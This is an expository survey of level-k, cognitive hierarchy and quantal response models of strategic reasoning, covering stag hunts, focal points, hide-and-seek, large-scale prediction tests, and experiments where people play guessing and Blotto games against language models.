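In the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version that Camerer and colleagues analyse, each player earns 1 if everyone cooperates, but a player who cooperates while anyone else plays safe earns nothing. A player who plays safe earns x, which is between 0 and 1, whatever the others do. Everyone cooperating and everyone playing safe are both equilibria, but everyone earns less in the second.

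Suppose there are two players and x is 0.4. A step-1 player in the CH model thinks the other chooses at random, so cooperating has an even chance of earning 1 and is worth 0.5. This is more than x, so she cooperates. A step-2 player expects a mixture of random players and cooperators, which makes cooperating look even better, and the same is true at every higher step. The only players who play safe are half of those at step 0. At τ = 1.5, step 0 is 22.3 percent of the population, so 89 percent of players cooperate.

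With a third player, a step-1 player values cooperating at only 0.25, because two random players both cooperate a quarter of the time. This is less than 0.4, so the step-1 player plays safe. Players at higher steps do the same, and 89 percent of players now play safe. Players in pairs cooperate when x is below 1/2, and players in threes cooperate when it is below 1/4. For any x between these values, adding a third player changes the prediction from cooperating to playing safe, although the payoffs and everyone's depth of reasoning are the same. Both members of a pair would cooperate 79 percent of the time, but all three members of a trio would do so only about once in 700 games.

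Experiments support the direction of this effect but do not test the 89 percent figure. Camerer and colleagues cite 1990 work by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil in which larger groups were more likely to end up in the worse equilibrium. The prediction also depends on step-1 players treating the others' choices as independent, like separate coin tosses. Crawford and colleagues point out that group size would make no difference to a player who expects all the others to act alike, because she would see them as one opponent. They also cite evidence that casts doubt on the assumption of independence.

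In two-player games of this kind, the CH model predicts that everyone from step 1 upwards will choose the option that pays best against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option. Game theorists call the corresponding equilibrium risk-dominant, and in experiments people tend to choose it over the equilibrium that would pay everyone more. Because the model predicts the same choice at each of these steps, these games cannot be used to measure how far anyone reasons.

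Crawford and colleagues apply the same analysis to an example from the economist Lawrence Summers. Investors each put $10 into a business. Those who stay earn $1 if it survives and lose their $10 if it fails, while those who withdraw neither gain nor lose. An investor should stay only if survival is more than 91 percent likely. In one version the business fails if anybody withdraws, and in the other it survives as long as no more than a third do. An L1 investor, who expects the others to choose at random, withdraws in both versions, however many investors there are. Summers thought staying was much more robust in the second version, and Crawford and colleagues share his intuition, but the simple level-k model predicts a run in both.

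### Focal points

In some games, unlike the stag hunt, the payoffs do not distinguish the options. If two people win a prize for naming the same one of four boxes, both naming any given box is an equilibrium, and all four equilibria pay the same. Traditional game theory leaves out the labels on the boxes because they do not affect the payoffs, so it gives no reason to expect people to match more than one time in four.

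Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people do much better than this. In his best-known question, two people have to meet in New York City without agreeing on a place beforehand, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. A focal point is an option like this, which people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) later ran coordination experiments in which the options also had everyday labels.

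In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) measured how well people match without communicating. Eighty students at the University of East Anglia tried to choose the same box as a partner, for £5 each, from a row of four or eight. One box in each row was meant to be the odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Students chose it 79 percent of the time in rows of four and 76 percent in rows of eight. At those rates, at least 62 and 58 percent of pairs would match, compared with 25 and 12.5 percent if everyone chose at random.

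### Level-k and team reasoning

The usual level-k model, in which L0 players choose every box equally often, cannot explain this success because it gives L1 players no reason to prefer any box. Level-k theorists therefore assume that L0 players favour whatever stands out. An L1 player then chooses the most noticeable box because she expects her partner to, an L2 player chooses it because L1 players do, and so on.

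Supporters of team reasoning think that people look for the rule that would be best for both players if both followed it, rather than trying to predict their partner's choice. "Choose the odd one out" is such a rule because it picks exactly one box, whereas "choose the one you like" fails when tastes differ. A team reasoner can settle on the odd box without first imagining what a thoughtless person would do.

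Team reasoning and the CH model make different predictions when the option people would pick spontaneously is not the one that a good joint rule selects. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) looked for such cases by giving the same people three tasks with the same labels. In the first, people picked a label and earned the same amount whatever they picked. In the second, they earned money for guessing what a picker had chosen. In the third, they tried to match a partner. The researchers took the first task as a direct measure of L0 and the second as a measure of L1. The results gave some support to both accounts, and the use of team reasoning varied between countries.

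Crawford and colleagues doubt that the first two tasks measure what they are supposed to. Even an L1 player knows that a coordination game differs from a request to pick something, so she may expect people to behave differently in it. Many of the labels also had pleasant or unpleasant associations, and people's liking for a label may affect picking more than coordinating. These objections are reasonable, but L0 becomes hard to observe if it may differ from what people do when they are not thinking strategically.

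Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) tested how well focal points work when two players' interests differ slightly. In unpaid pilot sessions in Chicago, people tried to choose the same building as a partner, either the famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building. When both matches were worth 100 to each player, 90 percent chose the Sears Tower. When the players preferred different buildings, with the preferred match worth 101 and the other 100, only about 60 percent did.

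They then ran paid sessions with the labels X and Y, of which X stands out more. The last column below gives the share of pairs that would match if these players met at random.

| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 if both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Pairs matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| 5 and 5.1 | 5.1 and 5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
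| 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| 5 and 10 | 10 and 5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Whenever the payoffs differed, players matched less often than they would have by tossing coins. With a difference of 0.1, most people in both roles chose the option their partner preferred, but with larger differences, most chose the option they preferred themselves.

Team reasoners should have ignored a difference of 0.1. Players who fail to match forgo at least 5, and only the labels distinguish the options in the same way for both players, so both should have chosen X. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain the results with a level-k model in which L0 players favor noticeable labels but favor their own higher payoff more. Suppose an L1 player thinks her partner is 52 percent likely to choose the partner's preferred option. Her expected payoff from choosing that option too is 0.52 × 5 = 2.60. Her expected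 payoff from choosing her own preferred option is 0.48 × 5.1 = 2.45 when the difference is 0.1, but 0.48 × 6 = 2.88 when it is 1. So she chooses her partner's preferred option in the first case and her own in the second. L2 players do the opposite of L1 players, so the model can fit these results only if L1s outnumber L2s.

The same experimenters found signs of team reasoning in some of their other games, so neither account explains all the results. Team reasoning applies to fewer games, because one rule is seldom best for both players when payoffs differ noticeably.

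### Hide-and-seek

Labels also affect people who are trying to avoid each other, which is harder to explain. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller had people play a game with four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A, A. A hider puts a prize in one box, then a seeker opens one box and wins if it contains the prize. In equilibrium both players choose every box equally often, so the seeker wins 25 percent of the time.

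Forty percent of hiders and 45 percent of seekers chose the third box, the A between the B and the end of the row. At those rates, seekers would find the prize 32 percent of the time. In *Fatal Attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) matched up equivalent roles and positions across six versions of the game and pooled the results, which covered 624 hiders and 560 seekers. Thirty-seven percent of hiders and 46 percent of seekers chose the third box or its equivalent. Rubinstein and his co-workers concluded that people were hardly thinking strategically. But hiders and seekers saw the same labels, so a liking for the third box does not by itself explain why seekers chose it more often.

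Crawford and Iriberri propose that people start their strategic reasoning from the same point. L0 players of both kinds favour the B, which stands out because of its label, and the two end boxes, which stand out because of their position. The third box stands out least. The model fits the data best if the ends attract L0 players more than the B does. The table shows how each level chooses and how common Crawford and Iriberri estimate it to be. Players choose at random among equally good boxes.

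| Level | Share of players | Hiders choose | Seekers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 19% | Third box | Either end |
| L2 | 32% | B or third box | Third box |
| L3 | 24% | Any except third box | B or third box |
| L4 | 25% | Either end | Any except third box |

An L1 hider avoids the places where an L0 seeker is likely to look, so he chooses the third box. An L2 seeker anticipates this and looks there. In total, 35 percent of hiders (all of L1 and half of L2) and 44 percent of seekers (all of L2 and half of L3) choose the third box. The model thus explains why the box is popular and why seekers choose it more often than hiders do, while assuming that both think equally far ahead.

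L1 and L2 players make up only 51 percent of this population and a quarter are at L4, which does not support the usual picture of shallow reasoning. Crawford and Iriberri suggest that people may reason more deeply in hide-and-seek because the strategic problem is so easy to see.

### How the choice of L0 decides the result

The 51 percent depends on an assumption about L0 players, although Crawford and Iriberri estimate that there are none. Crawford and Iriberri also fitted the same choices with two other versions of L0. Equilibrium has a log-likelihood of −1,641.4 (closer to zero is better).

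| L0 players' behaviour | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Choices made at random | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles favour boxes that stand out | 19% | 32% | 24% | 25% | 0% | −1,564.4 |
| Both roles avoid boxes that stand out | 36% | 9% | 36% | 18% | 0% | −1,562.5 |
| Seekers favour them, hiders avoid them | 66% | 34% | – | – | 72% | −1,563.8 |

The third version rules out L3 and L4 by assumption. All three versions fit the data about equally well. In the first, half the players reason three or four steps, but in the third, nobody reasons more than two and nearly three-quarters of choices are random errors. An analyst with only these data could report almost any depth of reasoning by choosing a suitable L0.

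Crawford and Iriberri prefer the first version because it seems psychologically natural and did well in other tests. They estimated each model on one version of the game and used it to predict the other five. Their model predicted better than every rival except the one in which hiders and seekers have different L0s. It predicted best in a related game with four playing cards (ace, two, three and joker), once they assumed that the ace and joker stand out.

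Direct evidence about what stands out is less favourable to the model. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured salience in four experiments, and the model could not explain people's behaviour when L0 was based on any of those measurements. Stefan Penczynski studied messages between team-mates playing hide-and-seek and found level-k reasoning in them, but the messages indicated that the B stands out far more than the ends, the reverse of Crawford and Iriberri's estimate.

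### Testing one L0 in several games

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues used the same rows of boxes in coordination games, hide-and-seek games, and "discoordination" games, where both players win if they choose different boxes. If L0 players respond only to the labels, they should behave the same way in all three games, so the test doesn't require researchers to judge which boxes stand out.

The coordination games then reveal what L0 players do. Players at every level above L0 choose the box that L0 players choose most often, so that box must be the odd one out. This fixes what each level should do in the other games:

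- Discoordinators choose the odd box if they are L2 or L4.
- Hiders choose it if they are L3 or L4.
- Seekers choose it if they are L1 or L4.

Each level from L1 to L3 appears once in this list, and L4 appears three times. So whatever the mixture of levels, the odd box should attract at least a third of choices on average across the three roles. Allowing for mistakes, at the rate Hargreaves Heap and colleagues estimated from the coordination games, lowers this minimum to 31 percent with four boxes and 28 percent with eight.

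Two hundred students played hide-and-seek for £10 a game, and the 80 coordinators also played as discoordinators. Nobody learned any results until the end.

| Choices of the odd box | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 79% | 76% |
| Discoordinators | 23% | 15% |
| Hiders | 15% | 9% |
| Seekers | 28% | 25% |
| Average of the last three roles | 22% | 16% |
| Lowest average the model allows | 31% | 28% |

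The averages are far too low. The model also implies that people in each role choose the odd box about equally often in short and long rows, but hiders and discoordinators chose it significantly less often when there were eight boxes. Hiders avoided the odd box, as L1 hiders should, but seekers chose it about a quarter of the time. If most people were L1s, seekers would have chosen it most of the time.

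Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also question how strongly the earlier success in hide-and-seek supports Crawford and Iriberri's model. They classify possible results by which box each role chooses most often and which role chooses its favourite more often. This gives 18 patterns, and plausible versions of the model could have produced seven of them. In their own games most like the original ones, seekers chose the equivalent of the third box 33 percent of the time, but hiders chose it only 26 percent of the time, barely above chance.

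Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that the test relies on a claim level-k theorists never made. He argues that an L0 player is naive about other people's incentives but can still tell a game of matching from a game of hiding. Crawford also thinks that people often use team reasoning in coordination games, and that when they do, their choices are not evidence about L0. He objects to labels with strong associations, such as "Hitler", but accepts that the main results hold without them.

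He answers that counting the 18 patterns treats them all as equally likely, when the fair comparison is with rival theories. Equilibrium models can reproduce the difference between hiders and seekers only by assuming, without explanation, that hiders dislike noticeable boxes about twice as strongly as seekers like them.

The reply is persuasive about hide-and-seek, where no rival explains the original results as simply. It is a weaker defence of level-k as a general theory. If L0 can change with the type of game, and some games prompt team reasoning instead, a researcher needs to know in advance which L0 applies to a new game, or whether players will use team reasoning. Crawford says nobody has yet defined team reasoning beyond pure coordination games, and he suspects a general theory of what stands out is impossible. He recommends experiments to find out which games prompt which kind of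 thinking.

The dispute affects some of the evidence on depth of reasoning more than the rest. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, assuming that L0 chooses at random gives a specific number for each level, and many subjects chose those exact numbers repeatedly. A game with four boxes has no such numbers to match, so a wrong assumption about L0 is much harder to detect.

### Sending a message first

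Players can avoid some of these difficulties if they are allowed to announce what they intend to do. But in standard theory, announcements do not change the payoffs, so players may treat "I will cooperate" as meaningless. Level-k models solve this problem by starting from the literal meaning of messages. In Crawford's 2003 model, L0 senders tell the truth, L0 receivers believe what they hear, and higher levels best-respond as usual.

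In a two-person stag hunt, a promise to cooperate from an L2 sender to an L1 receiver is enough to bring about cooperation. The receiver believes the promise and cooperates. The sender expects this, so her best choice is to make the promise and keep it. Robert Aumann had argued in 1990 that such promises are not credible, because even a player who intends to play safe loses nothing, and may gain, if the other cooperates. Crawford and colleagues report that Gary Charness and others have found such messages effective in experiments, but they also cite less favourable results by Kenneth Clark and co-workers.

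Crawford and colleagues summarise experiments showing that whether one or both players should send messages depends on the game. When players need reassurance, as in the stag hunt, two-way messages work better than one-way messages. When players need to do different things, as in the market entry game, or each prefers a different way of matching, one-way messages work better, because one player can announce a choice and the other can fit in with it, while plans announced simultaneously may clash. If both players do send messages, several rounds work better than one.

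Tore Ellingsen and Robert Östling (2010) showed that a level-k model can explain the first two findings. They assumed that L0 receivers ignore messages and choose at random, and that players tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. In their model, two players at L2 or above always reach the best outcome when their interests coincide. Messages help less in some other games, where players have reason to misrepresent their plans.

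When interests conflict completely, the same starting point leads an L1 sender to lie, because he expects the receiver to believe him. An L2 receiver expects a lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests. An L3 sender expects the receiver to do this, so he tells the truth. Crawford used this model to interpret the Allies' pretence in 1944 that they would invade at Calais instead of Normandy. The German defence of Calais fits an L1 receiver who believed the message, but it also fits an L4 receiver who expected a truthful message from an L3 sender.

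## How well the models predict choices in large collections of games

A researcher who can choose L0 after seeing the data can make a level-k model fit almost any result, as the rival accounts of hide-and-seek showed. A harder test is to estimate a model's parameters from some games and use them to predict choices in others. A model that fitted the first games well only because it had many adjustable parameters will usually do worse on the new ones.

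In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) tested the models on pooled data from ten published experiments, with 142 two-player games and about 14,000 choices. The pool includes the matrix games of Stahl and Wilson, Cooper and Van Huyck, and Costa-Gomes and co-workers. In 108 of the games, each player had three options.

The pool does not include Costa-Gomes and Crawford's sixteen guessing games, because they have so many options that the calculations would have taken too long. Those games produced the clearest examples of individual level-k players. In most of the games that are included, quite different rules often lead to the same choice.

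### Fitting on some games, scoring on others

Wright and Leyton-Brown divided the games at random into ten groups. They estimated each model's parameters from nine groups and scored the model by the likelihood it gave to the choices in the tenth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure ten times, with a new random division each time. Most subjects played several games, so the same person's choices could appear in both the estimation and test groups. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts choices in new games, but not how well it predicts the choices of new people.

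Testing models on new games often changes their ranking. Within a data set, a model's rank on the games used to fit it matched its rank on new games only 45 percent of the time. One eight-parameter model had the fifth-best fit but ranked fourteenth in prediction.

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five behavioural models:

- Level-k, with players at L0, L1 and L2. L1s and L2s make errors at a fixed rate but do not expect errors from others.
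- The Poisson CH model, in which only step-0 players choose at random.
- Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which choices are noisy but beliefs about others are correct.
- Noisy introspection, in an older version than the one Goeree, Louis and Zhang tested on the 11–20 game. Each deeper layer of reasoning is noisier than the last.
- Quantal level-k (QLk), from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 paper. Players are at L0, L1 or L2 and respond noisily. L2s expect noise from L1s but may misjudge how much.

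The models tested also included equilibrium plus an estimated share of random choices. The random share was necessary because, in 82 percent of the games, people made choices that every equilibrium rules out.

The models with noisy responses use the same formula as the 11–20 analysis, with a precision λ in place of 1/μ. With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.20, a player facing two options picks the better one 73 percent of the time when it is worth 5 cents more, and 98 percent of the time when it is worth 20 cents more.

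### Which models predicted best

QLk predicted the pooled choices best. Level-k and the CH model did about equally well in most data sets, which suggests that whether players think about one lower level or all of them matters little for prediction. QRE and noisy introspection beat those two models in about half of the individual data sets and lost in most of the rest, so a model that combined limited steps with noisy responses could be expected to beat both kinds. QLk combines them, and it generally did beat both.

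Equilibrium with random errors predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the data sets, and random choice made up well over half of its prediction. One of the exceptions was Stahl and Wilson's 1995 games, where the players were senior finance and accounting students, which may have helped the model predict their choices.

The choices people made were about 10^109 times as likely under QLk as under random guessing, and about 10^90 times as likely under the CH model. These ratios are so large because they multiply small advantages over the roughly 1,400 choices in each test group. In a game with three options, random guessing gives each option a probability of 33 percent. On a geometric average, the CH model gave the option a person actually chose about 39 percent, and QLk about 40 percent. The difference between the two models is statistically reliable, but it would hardly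 help anyone predict a single person's choice.

QLk's best-fitting parameters were also odd, because its L2 players expected L1s to respond with a precision of 0.05, which is noisier than the estimated 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that QLk was approximating CH, in which L2s believe they face a mixture of L1s and random players. Such a mixture looks like a group of very noisy L1s. They tested 29 variants and found that the best simple ones combined CH beliefs with noisy responses.

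They recommend Poisson-QCH (quantal cognitive hierarchy), which has only two parameters, τ and a single λ for everyone. It predicted slightly better than QLk, which has five. Their most accurate variant on average used level-k beliefs, but it had seven parameters and its accuracy varied more across divisions of the games.

Combining the two ideas also seems to work outside matrix games. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) introduces a Quantal Hierarchy model and compares its predictions with existing approaches in market entry, guessing, bargaining and centipede games. (In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or continue.) The new model had the best average rank, a measure used because error sizes are not comparable across such different games.

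### Can noise replace limited depth?

QRE explains departures from equilibrium without assuming that people stop reasoning after one or two steps or that they are wrong about others on average. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, people name lower numbers when the penalty for naming the higher one is large. Under QRE, a larger penalty lowers the expected payoff from high numbers, so people choose them less often. Because everyone expects others to do the same, high numbers become even riskier, and choices fall further.

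In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) showed that QRE and the CH model are special cases of one larger model. They let precision in QRE differ between players, then assumed that each player believes everyone else is less precise than he is but correctly judges the relative numbers of players at each lower level of precision. They call the result truncated QRE.

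Suppose precision can take only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and the shares of players at each value follow a Poisson distribution. A player with precision 0 chooses at random. A player with precision γ thinks that everyone else chooses at random, and responds noisily to that belief. A player with precision 2γ expects a mixture of those two groups, and responds less noisily. As γ grows, players with precision above 0 almost always choose the best response to their beliefs, and the model approaches the Poisson CH model. If all players have the same precision and know it, the model is ordinary QRE. QRE and CH therefore differ on two separate questions, whether people respond noisily to their beliefs and whether they underestimate others, and people may well do both.

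Rogers and colleagues ran 17 matrix games with 74 students from Caltech and UCLA. Two of the games show how each model can fail. One is a version of matching pennies in which each player's second option appears twice.

| | L | R | R (copy) | Actual share | QRE | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 50, 10 | 10, 20 | 10, 20 | 78% | 51% | 73% |
| D | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 10% | 24% | 14% |
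| D (copy) | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Actual share | 71% | 22% | 7% | | | |
| QRE | 33% | 34% | 34% | | | |
| CH | 50% | 25% | 25% | | | |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses U half the time and the column player chooses L a fifth of the time. A step-1 row player expects the column player to choose at random and picks U, which has an average payoff of 23.3, compared with 16.7 for D. A step-1 column player picks L for a similar reason. The CH model therefore predicts the popularity of both U and L. QRE does badly, partly because its noisy choice rule gives each copy of an option its own share, so duplicating an option raises the total share it is predicted to receive.

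The other game is one of Stahl and Wilson's, with rescaled payoffs. Both players face the same table, which gives a player's own payoff.

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C | Actual share | QRE | CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 | 63% | 64% | 33% |

An L1 player chooses B, which has the highest average payoff. An L2 player responds with A, an L3 player with B, and higher levels keep alternating between the two. None of them chooses C, although both players choosing C is an equilibrium and most people chose it. The CH model fits best with τ at zero, as it did in three of Stahl and Wilson's original games. QRE fits almost perfectly, but perhaps for the wrong reason, because the most popular option was not the best reply to the students' choices. Against those choices,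 B would have earned 53.0 on average and C 50.7, though with 74 students the difference could be chance.

The next table shows how well the models fitted all 17 games. Zero percent means a model did no better than random guessing, and 100 percent means it matched the actual share of every choice.

| | Parameters set separately for each game | One set of parameters for all games |
|---|---|---|
| CH | 82% | 33% |
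| QRE | 71% | 50% |
| Truncated QRE | 86% | 60% |

The CH model fits better than QRE when τ can change from game to game, but much worse when τ must be the same in every game. The estimates of τ for individual games ranged from 0 to 13.9, probably because τ compensates for things that the CH model leaves out. People may reason to different depths in different games, but it is hard to believe that the same students took no steps in one game and nearly fourteen in another.

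These figures measure fit, not prediction. Truncated QRE was bound to fit at least as well as the CH model, because it has an extra parameter and includes CH as an extreme case. But its advantage with one set of parameters is too large to dismiss, and Poisson-QCH, a closely related model, did well on new games in Wright and Leyton-Brown's test. In seven of the 17 games, adding noise to the CH model did not improve the fit.

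Rogers and colleagues also ran a version of Sovik's betting game, and their results show that both ingredients can matter in a single game. One of the two players sometimes knew in advance whether she would win a bet. She bet 5.5 percent of the time when she knew she would lose and 96.7 percent when she knew she would win. QRE predicted 12.9 and 78.7 percent, because the noise required to fit the harder decisions also applied to these obvious ones. The CH model predicted the obvious decisions well (2.3 and 97.7 percent) but was wrong about how often the other player would bet. Truncated QRE predicted both well and fit best overall. Subjects played 25 rounds, so their choices were not purely initial responses.

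### A less naive L0

All the models with levels in these comparisons assume that L0 players choose at random. This is implausible when an option gives everybody a terrible payoff. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for simple rules that a person might follow without considering what the other player wants. Four proved useful:

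- Choose the option with the highest possible payoff.
- Choose the option with the best worst case.
- Choose an option that could lead to the most equal payoffs.
- Choose the option that would pay most if the other player chose the same one.

An L0 player gives each rule a weight, w, and the probability of option a is proportional to

w₀ + Σ w_r f_r(a).

The sum is over the four rules, and f_r(a) is positive if rule r recommends option a and zero otherwise. If a rule recommends several options, they share its weight. If a rule recommends every option equally, the model ignores that rule. w₀ is the weight on purely random choice.

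In Stahl and Wilson's game above, the first rule selects B, which can yield 91. The second selects C, which never yields less than 43. The fourth also selects C, because its payoff of 53 is the highest available when both players choose the same option. The equality rule doesn't distinguish between the options, since each gives equal payoffs if both players choose it. So an L0 player can easily arrive at C, which no level-k player reaches from a random starting point.

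The new L0 considerably improved the predictions of all three models tested (level-k, CH and a quantal CH model). The two weaker models improved most, so a good part of their earlier disadvantage came from assuming that L0 players choose at random. Equality had by far the largest weight of the four rules, although nearly half the weight stayed on random choice. Adding two more rules made predictions worse. Adding versions of the four rules that use how much an option pays, not just whether it ranks first, improved predictions a little more.

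Wright and Leyton-Brown chose these four rules by comparing how well different sets predicted the same pool of games. They also ran a separate automated search that kept the final test games out of the selection, and its best model included the same four rules. Still, a new collection of games would be a fairer test of how much the rules help.

### How the count of levels changes

The estimates below come from models that predict or fit the same choices. The estimates in each row based on the CH family come from applying the Poisson formula to the estimated τ.

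| Model | Choices | Level 0 | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH, τ = 0.73 | Ten experiments | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Level-k with errors | Ten experiments | 18% | 82% | Not allowed |
| QLk | Ten experiments | 32% | 68% | Not allowed |
| Poisson-QCH, τ = 1.12 | Ten experiments | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| CH, τ = 0.53 | Rogers and colleagues | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| Truncated QRE, τ = 1.57 | Rogers and colleagues | 21% | 58% | 21% |

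Each group of rows covers the same people and the same choices. In the data from Rogers and colleagues, allowing for noise triples the estimated average number of steps. Truncated QRE can classify someone who makes a mistake as a noisy player at a higher step rather than as a step 0 player. The two highest figures for levels 1 and 2 come from models that do not include levels above 2.

The estimate of τ for the ten experiments is 0.73 (99 percent interval 0.70 to 0.76), about half the default of 1.5 that Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe this as a sharp contradiction. The estimate shows that 1.5 is a poor setting for predicting these games with the plain CH model. It is weaker evidence that people think less than Camerer and colleagues believed, because τ rises to 1.12 when the model allows for noisy responses.

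The share of level-0 players is also uncertain within a single model. In the level-k model, a random choice may come from a level-0 player or from a higher-level player's error, so the estimate of 18 percent has a 95 percent interval of 1 to 42 percent. The models with noisy responses put the share at about a third, with much less uncertainty. Wright and Leyton-Brown conclude that non-strategic play is probably common, and note that Burchardi and Penczynski reached a similar estimate from messages between team-mates.

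Modeling level-0 players as less naive also changes the estimated share of people at each level. For that study, Wright and Leyton-Brown used a version of Poisson-QCH with one more parameter, which lets the share at level 0 vary separately from the rest. With random level-0 players, it put 37 percent of people at level 0 and, judging from the later shift, at least about 20 percent above level 3, where Poisson-QCH puts only 3 percent. When level-0 players followed the four rules, the share at level 0 stayed at 37 percent, but about a fifth of the population moved from above level 3 to level 1. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that the high share above level 3 had only compensated for an unrealistic model of level 0. With the more detailed rules, the share at level 0 rose to 65 percent, leaving at most 35 percent for levels 1 and 2.

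The two-thirds of people in the last figure can still be choosing carefully, because the rules use the payoffs and some require careful comparison. An L1 player, who expects random choices, picks the option with the highest average payoff and so also ignores what the other player wants. Whether an analyst calls such a person L0 or L1 is therefore partly a matter of labelling. It is more meaningful to separate people who consider the other player's incentives from people who do not, and on that definition many of the usual L1s belong with the L0s.

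Whether these data show that a majority of all players are at levels 1 and 2 thus depends on the model. The evidence is stronger for players above level 0, because most of them are at levels 1 and 2 in every row of the table, although two of the models allow no other result.

The improvement in prediction from each extra level is more informative than the shares of players at each level. Wright and Leyton-Brown tested quantal cognitive hierarchy models with different maximum levels, in which level-0 players choose at random. Each model's score is the power of ten by which it beat random guessing on new games.

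| Highest level allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 87.4 | 106.7 | 110.4 | 110.9 | 111.2 | 111.4 |

Allowing a second level improves the predictions a great deal, so some people must be responding to what others want. A third level adds a little, and further levels add almost nothing. Some people could still be reasoning further without the data showing it, because most of the games have only three options and a level-5 player often makes the same choice as a lower-level player.

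## People playing against AI systems, and AI systems predicting people

In nearly all the experiments so far, people played against other people. In the rest, they played against computers that chose at random or followed a rule the experimenter had explained. Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. But people playing against an LLM aren't told how it will choose, so they have to form a belief about it, as they would about a stranger.

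### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three. The students came mainly from quantitative subjects, and only one had taken a course in economics or game theory. The winner of each game received £3, or a share of it after a tie. Each student played first against two other students and later against two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Nobody saw any results until the end. Students earned £17 on average for the whole session, including a £5 show-up fee and earnings from other tasks.

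| | Against two students | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Share guessing zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |
| Average guess, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average. Most of the others guessed higher, but by only 7 points. Much of the fall in the average guess came from more students guessing zero: 11, up from 3.

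These students greatly overestimated their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both had chosen 50. The mistake did not stop the students from winning, because any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50, so a win did not show that a student had predicted the chatbots well. If a student chooses zero, for example, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50.

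One weakness is that every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the chatbots. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several similar games before the one against people, which should have reduced this effect. In those sessions alone, the difference between the averages shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of zero, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, is borderline significant (p = 0.066).

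### A different belief or deeper reasoning?

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their guesses against the chatbots. Of the 11 who chose zero, six said that the chatbots could reason their way to zero or would already know the game. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize. The second reason is odd, since the prize is £3 however many players share it, and all three would split it equally if they chose the same number, whether or not it was zero.

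Both reasons are beliefs about the opponent. At least eight of the 11 had guessed above zero against other students, although they were evidently able to find the equilibrium, or became able to during the session. Their earlier guesses probably reflected what they expected of their classmates, as in the experiments where undergraduates faced graduate students. A student may also choose zero against a chatbot without reasoning, assuming that a computer will give the right answer. The lower guesses are therefore good evidence that some people hold different beliefs about language models than about other students, but not that they think harder when they face one.

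Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the shift to zero came mainly from students with high strategic ability. To qualify, a student had to choose zero in at least one two-player game, where zero can never lose, and pass two checks that their choices followed from what they knew or expected. About 36 percent of this group chose zero against the chatbots, compared with 10 percent of the others, again a borderline result. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the group had 12 or 17 members and whether four or six of them chose zero. The pattern is plausible, since someone has to know about the equilibrium to expect an opponent to play it, but the evidence is thin.

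### A game in which people hardly adjusted

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found that people played almost the same way whether or not language models were among their opponents. They used a version of the Colonel Blotto game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. An even split of about 11 trips per state is a natural L0 strategy. An L1 player gives up one state and moves its trips to the other eight to beat an L0 opponent there, an L2 player gives up two, and so on.

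In autumn 2025, just over 200 volunteers recruited through YouTube and social media submitted strategies for three tournaments. The first had only human entries, the second added a couple of dozen from language models, and the third had 207 from people and 207 from models. The most common human strategy, concentrating on five states, made up 55, 50 and 48 percent of human entries in the three tournaments.

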